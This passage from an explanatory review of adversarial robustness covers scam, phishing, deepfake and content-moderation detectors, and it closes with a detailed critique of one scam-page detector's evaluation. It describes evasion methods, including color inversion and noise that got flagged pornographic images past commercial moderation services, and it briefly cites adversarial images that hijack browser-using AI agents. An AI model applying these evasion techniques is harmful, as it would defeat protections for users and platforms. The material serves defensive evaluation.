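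The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research implementations, and the best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

Agents have also begun to improve the attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 published ones. The researchers argue that such automated attacks should be the minimum standard for testing defenses. A detector's developer can add an agent to the fifth step of the procedure at little expense. Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking that the perturbed inputs stay within the budget and cause errors, but a failed attempt shows only that one more attack didn't work.

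## Changes that fall outside the perturbation budget

Even a thorough adaptive attack tests a detector only on the changes that the threat model permits. Training at one norm and one ε does not guarantee robustness to other changes, and real attackers, who are not bound by ε, can alter an input in any way that leaves the fake convincing or the scam working. For example, the attacks in *PhishLang* (2024), which introduces a browser-based phishing detector, altered phishing websites without changing their layout. The developers wrote six patches to counter these attacks.

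### A shift of one pixel

If someone shifts a picture one pixel to the right, it looks the same. But every pixel takes the value of its left neighbor, so the change at row i and column j is

δᵢ,ⱼ = xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ

In a clear sky, neighboring pixel values differ by only a level or two, so shifting the image by one pixel changes them by less than the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. At an edge, neighboring values usually differ by more than 8 levels, so the same shift exceeds the budget.

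Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels whose left half has the gray level 50 and whose right half has the level 200. The shift changes a single column of pixels, which is 224 × 3 = 672 values, by 150 levels each:

‖δ‖∞ = 150/255 ≈ 0.59

‖δ‖₂ = (150/255) × √672 ≈ 15.2

The ℓ∞ norm of the change is almost 19 times the budget. Noise that moves all 150,528 values by the full 8 levels has an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2. The shifted image is farther from the original than this most extreme permitted noise in both norms, although only 0.4% of its values changed. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is not evidence that a detector will classify the shifted image correctly, though it may well do so.

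### Other norms and larger budgets

The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes:

‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|

On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ1 budget of 4 lets an attacker change four values from black to white, or all 3,072 values by a third of a level each. This budget is far smaller in total than noise of 8 levels everywhere, which has an ℓ1 norm of about 96. However, it lets the attacker concentrate the whole change on a few values, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels forbids.

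In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) used an ℓ1 version of APGD to attack several networks with this budget. The success rates below count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | ℓ1 attack success | Accuracy under attack |
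|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Adversarial training in ℓ∞ | 90.1% | 28.5% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial training in several norms | 81.7% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Adversarial training in ℓ1 | 87.1% | 8.7% | 79.5% |

The attack succeeded more than three times as often against the ℓ∞-trained network as against the ℓ1-trained one. Architecture may explain part of the gap, because the ℓ∞-trained network is a vision transformer and the two below it are convolutional networks. The attack also used only one random start, so all these accuracies are upper bounds.

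Shirian and colleagues then limited how far the attacks could change any single value. With a limit of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success against ordinary networks. APGD lost more than 5% of its success against the ℓ∞-trained networks even at 64/255, the loosest limit in the experiment. This would make sense if ℓ∞ training had removed many of the harmful changes that are small and widely spread, so that the attacker had to make large changes to a few values. However, another ℓ1 attack lost nothing on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, which does not fit this pattern.

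Talluri tested ten ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench in three norms. Robust accuracy averaged over the three norms was 12.3 points lower than in the ℓ∞ norm alone, and robust accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Accuracy was consistently lowest in the ℓ1 norm. But the size of the drop depends on the budgets, and there is no set rule for which of Talluri's ℓ1 budgets, from 1 to 10, corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Talluri also describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing under the worst attack.

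Protection also weakens when an attack uses the same norm with a larger budget. One adversarially trained classifier described earlier lost about three quarters of its accuracy under attack when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. Scammers have no reason to stay within 8/255 if their victims would also overlook a change of 16/255.

### Ordinary image transformations

Attackers can also change an image without computing anything from a model. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) applied simple edits to 1,000 pornographic images and submitted them to three commercial moderation services: Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud SafeSearch and OpenAI's omni-moderation. The table shows the share of originally flagged images that each service accepted as safe after the edit.

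| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the color | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Swapping the color channels | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Inverting the colors | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. For each image, Alecci and colleagues used the strongest noise that kept structural similarity to the original at 0.6 or more (identical images score 1). At that level the noise is easy to see, but the content often remains recognizable.

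Inverting an image's colors replaces each value v with 255 − v, a change of |255 − 2v| levels. Only values from 124 to 131 stay within a budget of 8/255. The result looks obviously different from the original, but someone can still use it to distribute the image, because the recipient can restore the original by inverting the colors again.

The results also depended on the content. Inversion got 34.7% of flagged images past OpenAI's service in a collection of sexual, violent and self-harm images, and 21.5% in a collection of hateful memes. In the first collection, self-harm images were the easiest to get past the service.

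Alecci and colleagues had no access to the models, so their experiment can't show whether adversarial training would have helped. An operator could counter inversion by also checking an inverted copy of every image, but this doubles the number of checks and doesn't help against noise.

### Perturbations that survive an upload

Social media sites shrink and compress uploaded images. This can destroy a perturbation, but it can also change pixel values by more than 8 levels. A detector trained at 8/255 may therefore receive an image outside its budget even though the attacker stayed inside it.

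Mavali, Ricker and colleagues simulated such uploads in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024). They attacked four detectors at a budget of 8/255. For the attacks in the table below, they computed the perturbations on detectors other than the target. Moderate processing shrank the images to 75% of their size and compressed them as JPEG files at quality 50. Heavy processing added blur and noise, shrank the images to 50% and compressed them at quality 20. The table gives the four detectors' average AUC on photographs and images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4.

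| Attack | No processing | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| PGD on one other detector | 58.6% | 65.6% | 60.2% |
| One perturbation for all images of a class | 46.9% | 57.1% | 57.5% |
| PGD on the three other detectors | 23.4% | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| The same, with random resizing | 4.1% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

In the last row, the attack randomly resized the image before many of its gradient computations. The perturbation therefore had to work at several sizes, which probably explains why it survived moderate processing well. An AUC of 11.3% means the detectors usually gave photographs a higher "generated" score than they gave generated images.

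The first row shows that heavy processing alone causes much of the drop in detector performance. One detector's AUC fell from 98.8% to 40.3% on processed images with no adversarial perturbation.

Mavali and colleagues also used the resizing attack on Hive, a commercial detector, with all four research detectors as surrogates. They tested only about 100 photographs and 100 generated images. At 8/255, Hive's accuracy fell from 96% to 84% on the generated images and from 99% to 52% on the photographs. The attack would therefore have been much more useful for discrediting a genuine photograph than for passing off a fake. Hive confirmed the findings.

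### Reworded phishing messages

Phishing messages have no pixel budget, and their senders can rewrite them freely as long as the recipient still clicks. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, tested DistilBERT and a simple linear model based on word frequencies, neither of which had undergone adversarial training. They used 275 emails that other researchers had altered in 2023 with four attacks on words and characters, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug.

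| Detector and test set | Accuracy | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, ordinary emails | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Word frequencies, altered emails | 64.0% | 87.1% | 30.4% |
| DistilBERT, ordinary emails | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| DistilBERT, altered emails | 63.6% | 90.8% | 24.1% |

An accuracy of 64% is barely better than the 59.3% that flagging every message would score on these emails. But the drop in accuracy overstates what a phisher could achieve, because 85 of DistilBERT's 100 errors were legitimate emails wrongly flagged, and phishers have no reason to reword other people's legitimate mail. The share of phishing emails missed is more relevant, and it rose from about 1% to 9% for DistilBERT and 13% for the simpler model.

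These figures could also understate the threat, because nobody adapted the 275 emails in the stored test set to the two detectors. Training on word substitutions would cover only the edits on the developer's list.

The altered emails also came from a different collection than the training data, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi had no results for the emails' original wording. Some of the errors, particularly the false alarms, may therefore not have been caused by the rewording.

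### New data without an attacker

A detector can fail on unfamiliar data even if nobody has altered the messages. In *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026) trained DistilBERT to sort emails into legitimate mail, spam and phishing. They tested two versions on emails like those in the training data and on 369 real phishing messages kept out of training.

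| Measure | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing caught, own test set | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Phishing caught, held-out real phishing | 0.8% | 87.3% |
| Legitimate mail wrongly flagged | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The first version caught about 3 of the 369 messages, and the later one caught about 322. Testing the first version on its own test set would not have revealed this failure at any ε, because the real messages weren't small perturbations of the messages in that set. Serrano and colleagues' deepfake detectors similarly lost their protection on faces from another collection.

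Between the two versions, Ismail and colleagues redesigned the training data. They moved about 85% of their real phishing messages into the training set and limited the share of any single source. They paired difficult phishing messages with almost identical legitimate ones, so that the model couldn't rely on a telltale phrase. They also added character errors to about a quarter of the phishing messages and a twelfth of the legitimate ones.

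Ismail and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new data, and their experiments give no grounds for crediting adversarial training. They describe single-step training on embedding perturbations with ε = 0.01, the same budget that Sajad U P used, but don't say whether the first version was trained this way. If it was, the perturbations failed to prevent the collapse. If it wasn't, the perturbations were added at the same time as the new data, and no experiment separates the two effects.

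The 87.3% also comes from an easier test than the 0.8%, because once most of the real phishing was in the training set, the 369 messages came from familiar sources. The researchers kept all variants of a phishing campaign on the same side of the split, so the later version couldn't simply recognize templates. Its performance could still be much lower on a collection not represented in its training data.

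The later version handles deliberate edits with preprocessing that undoes known tricks. It replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, deletes invisible characters and rejoins words spaced out letter by letter. Ismail and colleagues applied twelve meaning-preserving edits to phishing messages that the detector already caught, and it caught all the edited messages too. Such a list of edits comes closer than an ε to describing what a phisher can do, but it covers only tricks that the developers thought of. They acknowledge that a new kind of encoding needs a new preprocessing step.

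### What small-budget robustness carries over

There is still a good case for testing at a small budget. Write S for the set of all changes that a real attacker could make and B for the changes within the budget. If S includes all of B, then

robust accuracy over S ≤ robust accuracy over B

If an image detector fails at 8/255, it is not robust to a real attacker who uploads image files and can set every pixel. Tests of shifts or inverted colors aren't needed to show this. The same reasoning doesn't apply to PGD on word embeddings, because most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to text anyone can type. A text detector can therefore fail in embedding space and still be robust to real attackers.

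A budget is also easy to measure. Two laboratories can check that a perturbation stays within 8/255 and compare their results, whereas finding out whether an altered image still deceives people requires showing it to them. Replacing ε with another measure doesn't remove the problem, because the similarity limit of 0.6 in the moderation experiment is as much a matter of choice as 8/255.

Training at a small budget sometimes also helps against changes outside it. In Shirian and colleagues' experiment, the ℓ1 attack succeeded on 96.0% of images against the ordinary network and 28.5% against the ℓ∞-trained one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' text encoders, trained on single-character edits, also did better against edits of up to five characters.

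Mavali and colleagues found a large benefit for UnivFD when they replaced its CLIP encoder with versions hardened by the frozen-copy method at 2/255 and 4/255 and retrained the classifier. They tested the retrained detectors against the resizing attack at 8/255. The AUCs are averages over three image collections.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, moderate processing | Attacked, heavy processing |
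|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 55.7% |
| Hardened at 2/255 | 88.4% | 69.0% | 78.8% | 73.8% |
| Hardened at 4/255 | 84.4% | 75.7% | 78.3% | 74.6% |

The detectors kept most of their performance even though their encoders had not been trained on the larger budget or the upload processing. But the perturbations were made using other detectors. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a similar detector directly at 8/255, its accuracy was 3.4%. The hardened encoders therefore seem to protect against attackers who have only public models, but not against those who have the detector itself.

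The evidence for phishing detectors is weaker. Chiper and Ionescu conclude that adversarial training makes their detectors substantially more robust, but they trained and tested on the same kind of character edits. In Sajad U P's tests on character errors, a detector trained only on embedding perturbations gained far less than the one trained on such errors.

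## Checking one published result: a scam-page detector that reads screenshots and text

King and colleagues report that adversarial training raised the detection rate of PP3D, a scam-page detector, from 4.0% to 99.4% under their strongest attack, one of the largest gains from this kind of training. They describe the detector and the tests in enough detail for readers to examine what that gain depends on.

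### The detector, the attack and the retraining

PP3D has two branches. In the first, a compact image network turns the screenshot into 576 numbers. In the second, the open-source program Tesseract extracts the text from the screenshot, and a small variant of BERT turns that text into 128 numbers. A final classifier combines all 704 numbers into one score for "scam" and one for "harmless".

King and colleagues attacked the image branch with white-box PGD at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They had GPT-4.1 mini alter the extracted text at five levels of severity to imitate the misreadings that perturbed pixels might cause, but they did not attack Tesseract itself. They paired each image budget with one text level.

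King and colleagues then retrained the detector. Each epoch contained 10,000 clean pairs of screenshot and text, plus 2,000 perturbed pairs from each of the five levels, so half the pairs were perturbed. They call this a curriculum, a word that usually means moving from easy examples to hard ones, but every epoch included all five levels. Strictly, this is retraining rather than late fine-tuning, but the evidence for both is a higher score on perturbed test inputs.

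The last two columns give the share of the 500 scam test pages that the detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The similarity score compares sentence embeddings of the altered and original text, and identical texts score 1.

| Image budget | Text alteration | Mean character edits | Similarity | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
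| 2/255 | Level 1: typos, misread characters | 34 | 0.931 | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| 4/255 | Level 2: typos and light rewording | 150 | 0.934 | 81.6% | 99.8% |
| 8/255 | Level 3: misleading insertions, reordering | 195 | 0.884 | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| 16/255 | Level 4: reversed meaning | 212 | 0.815 | 56.4% | 98.2% |
| 32/255 | Level 5: garbled text | 274 | 0.264 | 4.0% | 99.4% |

### Were the test images recomputed?

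King and colleagues don't say whether they ran PGD again on the retrained detector. If they reused the earlier images, the last column comes from a stored perturbed test set.

The retrained detector probably wasn't tested against a strong attack generated anew for it. It caught 99.8% of scam pages at 2/255 and 99.4% at 32/255. Making the perturbation budget 16 times as large normally reduces accuracy far more, even for adversarially trained models. The image classifier used earlier to illustrate the signs of gradient masking fell from 43.65% accuracy at 8/255 to 0.49% at 32/255. PP3D also had little readable text to use at the highest perturbation level.

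The detector may also have learned to flag the noise and garbling themselves, which could explain the flat results. King and colleagues don't say whether they perturbed harmless pages in training. One test would be to add the same noise and garbling to harmless pages and count how many the detector flags.

### Did the attack target the whole detector?

King and colleagues write that PGD targeted "the visual feature extractor". The attack may have used the gradient of the final score, or it may only have pushed the 576 image features away from their original values. The second version is weaker, because a large shift in those features need not lower the scam score.

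An attack on a scam page's image can fail if it ignores the page's text. Suppose a simplified detector adds an image score and a text score and flags totals above zero, and a scam page gets +3 for its image and +4 for its text. An attack that lowers the image score to −1 makes the image look harmless on its own, but the total is still +3, so the page is flagged. To get the page through, the attacker has to lower the image score to −4 or lower, and an attacker who ignores the text has no reason to go that far.

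Nobody aimed the text alterations at the detector either. The language model wrote one version per level without seeing any scores, whereas a scammer with a copy of the detector could try many versions and keep the best. At Level 4, the retrained detector missed 1.8% of pages. If each new version had an independent 1.8% chance of success, trying 20 would succeed on

1 − 0.982²⁰ ≈ 30%

of pages. The true figure is probably lower, since some pages are easy to recognize in any version.

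### Why did the undefended detector catch 84% at 8/255?

Most of the undefended detectors discussed earlier fell to almost zero accuracy under white-box attack at 8/255 or less, but PP3D still caught 84.0% of scam pages under attack before any adversarial training.

Web pages are not unusually hard to attack. *AdVersarial* (2018) tested ad blockers that recognize ads by their appearance. Attacks with budgets of 2/255 to 4/255 succeeded 100% of the time against all three neural networks that examined individual page frames.

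PP3D's detection rate also rose from 81.6% to 84.0% when the budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255. Such a rise can be a sign of a poor search, but the text also changed from Level 2 to Level 3, and the Level 3 text may have been easier to recognize as a scam.

The attack's search may have been too short. King and colleagues used the attack library Foolbox but don't report the number of steps. Foolbox's default is 40 steps of ε/30 from a random start, which can move a pixel value by at most 1.33ε. The allowed range is 2ε wide, so about a third of values can't reach the end of the range that would most help the attack.

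The text branch may also have kept many pages above the threshold by itself. The published results don't show each branch's contribution separately, because King and colleagues always perturbed the image and the text together. The steepest fall, from 56.4% to 4.0%, came when the text went from fluent to garbled, so the garbling may have done more damage than the pixel noise. Ten more tests, one for each of the five image perturbations and five text alterations on its own, would show how much each contributed.

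### Do training and testing share one recipe?

King and colleagues describe one image attack, one set of budgets and one set of instructions for altering text, and they apparently used the same ones for training and testing. Their detector may therefore resist only the attacks it was trained on, as happened with the deepfake detectors that Serrano and colleagues retrained on a single attack.

The test pages could also come from scam campaigns that the detector had seen in training, and many sites in a campaign show nearly the same page. The last column of the table therefore describes results on perturbations like those used in training, applied to scams the detector may already have seen. Testing with a budget of 12/255, a different loss and a second language model would be an easy way to make the perturbations less familiar.

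### Could a real scam page produce these inputs?

Level 4 might turn "Your machine is infected" into "Your machine is safe". A scam that showed visitors the second message would fail. The alteration makes sense only if visitors still see the original words and Tesseract misreads them.

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, altered images of printed text so that Tesseract read chosen words as their opposites. Small changes not aimed at a particular misreading usually made Tesseract reject the text or return gibberish. Level 5 may therefore be easier to produce by changing pixels than the fluent reversals of Level 4.

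It is unknown whether a scammer could cause either within PP3D's budgets. Song and Shmatikov set no ℓ∞ limit. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), flipping one pixel made Tesseract read a different English word in about half of 100 images of four-letter words. But flipping a pixel from black to white changes it by 255 levels, about eight times PP3D's largest budget.

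In the browser, both branches depend on the same pixels, so noise that fools the image network also affects the text Tesseract extracts. King and colleagues altered the text separately, so they tested pairs of screenshot and text that may never occur together. Their test could be harder than a real attack at some perturbation levels and easier at others.

The scammer also has to control the pixels that remain after resizing. PP3D shrinks screenshots that are too large for a canvas of 1920 × 1080 pixels, places each one in the middle of the canvas, fills the margins with black and halves the result. On a full-size screen this is only a small obstacle. If the resizing averages blocks of four pixels, raising all four by 8 levels raises the result by 8. On a phone screen of 360 × 640 pixels, however, the page covers only

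(360 × 640) / (1920 × 1080) ≈ 11%

of the canvas, and the scammer can't change the black margins. King and colleagues don't mention excluding the margins from the attack. If PGD changed them as well, it had more power than a real attacker would have on a phone.

Resizing can help the attacker too. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that scaling algorithms may give some pixels more influence than others, so an attacker who changes those pixels can control how the smaller image looks. The detector would then receive a different picture from the one visitors see. Area scaling, which averages all the pixels, is one defense, but King and colleagues don't say which resizing method they used.

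A perturbation added through page code can survive all these steps. In *AdVersarial*, an almost transparent pattern laid over a whole page hid every advertisement in the test from a detector that shrinks pages to 416 × 416 pixels. The pattern still worked after scrolling and changes in window size.

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness if it ignores how the page is processed before reaching the model. In *EnvInjection*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) attacked AI agents that operate a browser using screenshots. When they computed noise directly on a screenshot and put it into the page, the attack never worked, because the display's color settings altered the noise. Once they accounted for the color settings and resizing, the attack almost always worked. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues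 (2026) likewise found that earlier attacks on web agents rarely succeeded, while one designed around the agent's whole processing chain usually did.

PP3D's browser extension also takes two shortcuts that the test left out. It reuses its last verdict if the screen has barely changed. It also accepts any page on the 100,000 most popular domains without running the detector, so a scam page on one of those domains would get through without any perturbation.

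### Which differences are noise?

A test on 500 scam pages gives only an estimate of the detection rate. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, and it works well even near 0% and 100%:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the measured rate, n = 500 and z = 1.96.

| Image budget | Missed before | Interval for detection rate | Missed after | Interval for detection rate |
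|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.2–100% | 0 | 99.2–100% |
| 2/255 | 16 | 94.9–98.0% | 1 | 98.9–100% |
| 4/255 | 92 | 78.0–84.8% | 1 | 98.9–100% |
| 8/255 | 80 | 80.5–87.0% | 1 | 98.9–100% |
| 16/255 | 218 | 52.0–60.7% | 9 | 96.6–99.1% |
| 32/255 | 480 | 2.6–6.1% | 3 | 98.3–99.8% |

At each perturbed level, the intervals before and after retraining don't overlap, so the gains are not due to which pages happened to be in the test, but some differences within a column could be. The intervals for 4/255 and 8/255 before retraining overlap widely, and another sample of pages could easily reverse their order. It could just as easily reverse the order of the last two rows, which have 9 and 3 misses. A split as uneven as 9 misses to 1 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the dip at 16/255 compared with 8/255 is probably real.

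The intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they treat the 500 pages as independent and pages from one campaign look alike. With m pages per campaign and a correlation of ρ between their results, the test is worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent pages. If the pages came evenly from all 74 campaigns in the main collection and ρ were 0.5, that would be about 129 pages. The intervals would be roughly twice as wide, and those at 2/255 would overlap. No interval of this kind accounts for a weak attack, which would give misleading results on any number of pages.

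The threshold is even less certain than the detection rates, because it depends on about five harmless pages. If a detector flags 5 of 500 harmless pages, the interval for its false-positive rate is 0.4–2.3%. For someone who visits 50 less popular pages a day, that could mean anything from one false alarm every five days to more than one a day. One harmless page that PP3D wrongly flagged was a cosmetics shop with a "Spin to Win" pop-up. A few more such pages in the sample would have raised the threshold and could have lowered every detection rate in the table.

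The table may also use a different threshold from the extension. King and colleagues say the detector chooses the class with the higher score, so it flags a page when the scam probability exceeds 50%. An accurate detector may have to lower its threshold far below 50% before it flags as many as 1% of harmless pages. If the table's threshold were 5%, an attack that cut a page's scam probability from 99% to 20% would get the page past the extension, but the table would still count it as caught. This could explain part of the surprising 84.0%.

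### Scams collected months later

King and colleagues have better evidence that PP3D recognizes new scams. They trained ten versions of the detector, each with one scam campaign left out, and tested each version on the omitted campaign. Together, the ten versions detected 99.3% of 2,039 scam pages at a 1% false-positive rate. In a similar test with nine screen sizes, the detectors caught 99.8% of scam pages on sizes missing from their training data.

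Several months after the main collection, the researchers gathered 137 screenshots from ten new campaigns. The detector caught all but three of them (97.8%). The interval is 93.8–99.3%, and it would be wider if it accounted for similar pages within each campaign. Scammers designed these pages for real victims, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers generated perturbations. But the harmless pages came from the original collection, so the test doesn't measure false alarms on newer sites.

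This was the detector before adversarial retraining. King and colleagues don't report how the retrained version performs on new campaigns, and it could be worse. Sun and colleagues' face detectors, for example, often became much less accurate on unfamiliar collections after adversarial training. Testing the retrained detector on the same 137 screenshots would take very little time.

### An experiment to settle the robustness claim

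A tester would first freeze the retrained detector and set its threshold on 10,000 harmless pages not used elsewhere in the test. With that many pages, the interval for a measured false-positive rate of 1% would shrink to 0.8–1.2%. Finding them would be easy, since King and colleagues collected more than 780,000 harmless screenshots.

The tester would then take scam pages from campaigns left out of the retraining and add perturbations of up to 8/255 through the pages' code. A browser would display each page at several screen sizes, and the extension's resizing step and Tesseract would produce the detector's inputs. The tester would run PGD on the difference between the two final scores, using a smooth approximation of the resizing step. During the search, the tester would rerun Tesseract and favor pixel changes that also damage the text.

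The search would continue with more steps and restarts until the success rate leveled off. A page would count as missed if any attack got it past the threshold, including perturbations made for the original detector. The same procedure should bring the original detector's detection rate close to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak to test the retrained detector.

If the retrained detector still caught 95% of the scam pages, that would be good evidence of robustness at 8/255. If it caught few of them, the published 99.8% would mostly reflect resistance to the perturbations in King and colleagues' own test. A much smaller experiment could refute the claim for full-size screens, where the page controls every pixel. It would run PGD on the retrained detector's final score, using scam pages from the original test with their text unchanged. If many of those pages got through, there would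 be no need to build the rest of the larger experiment.
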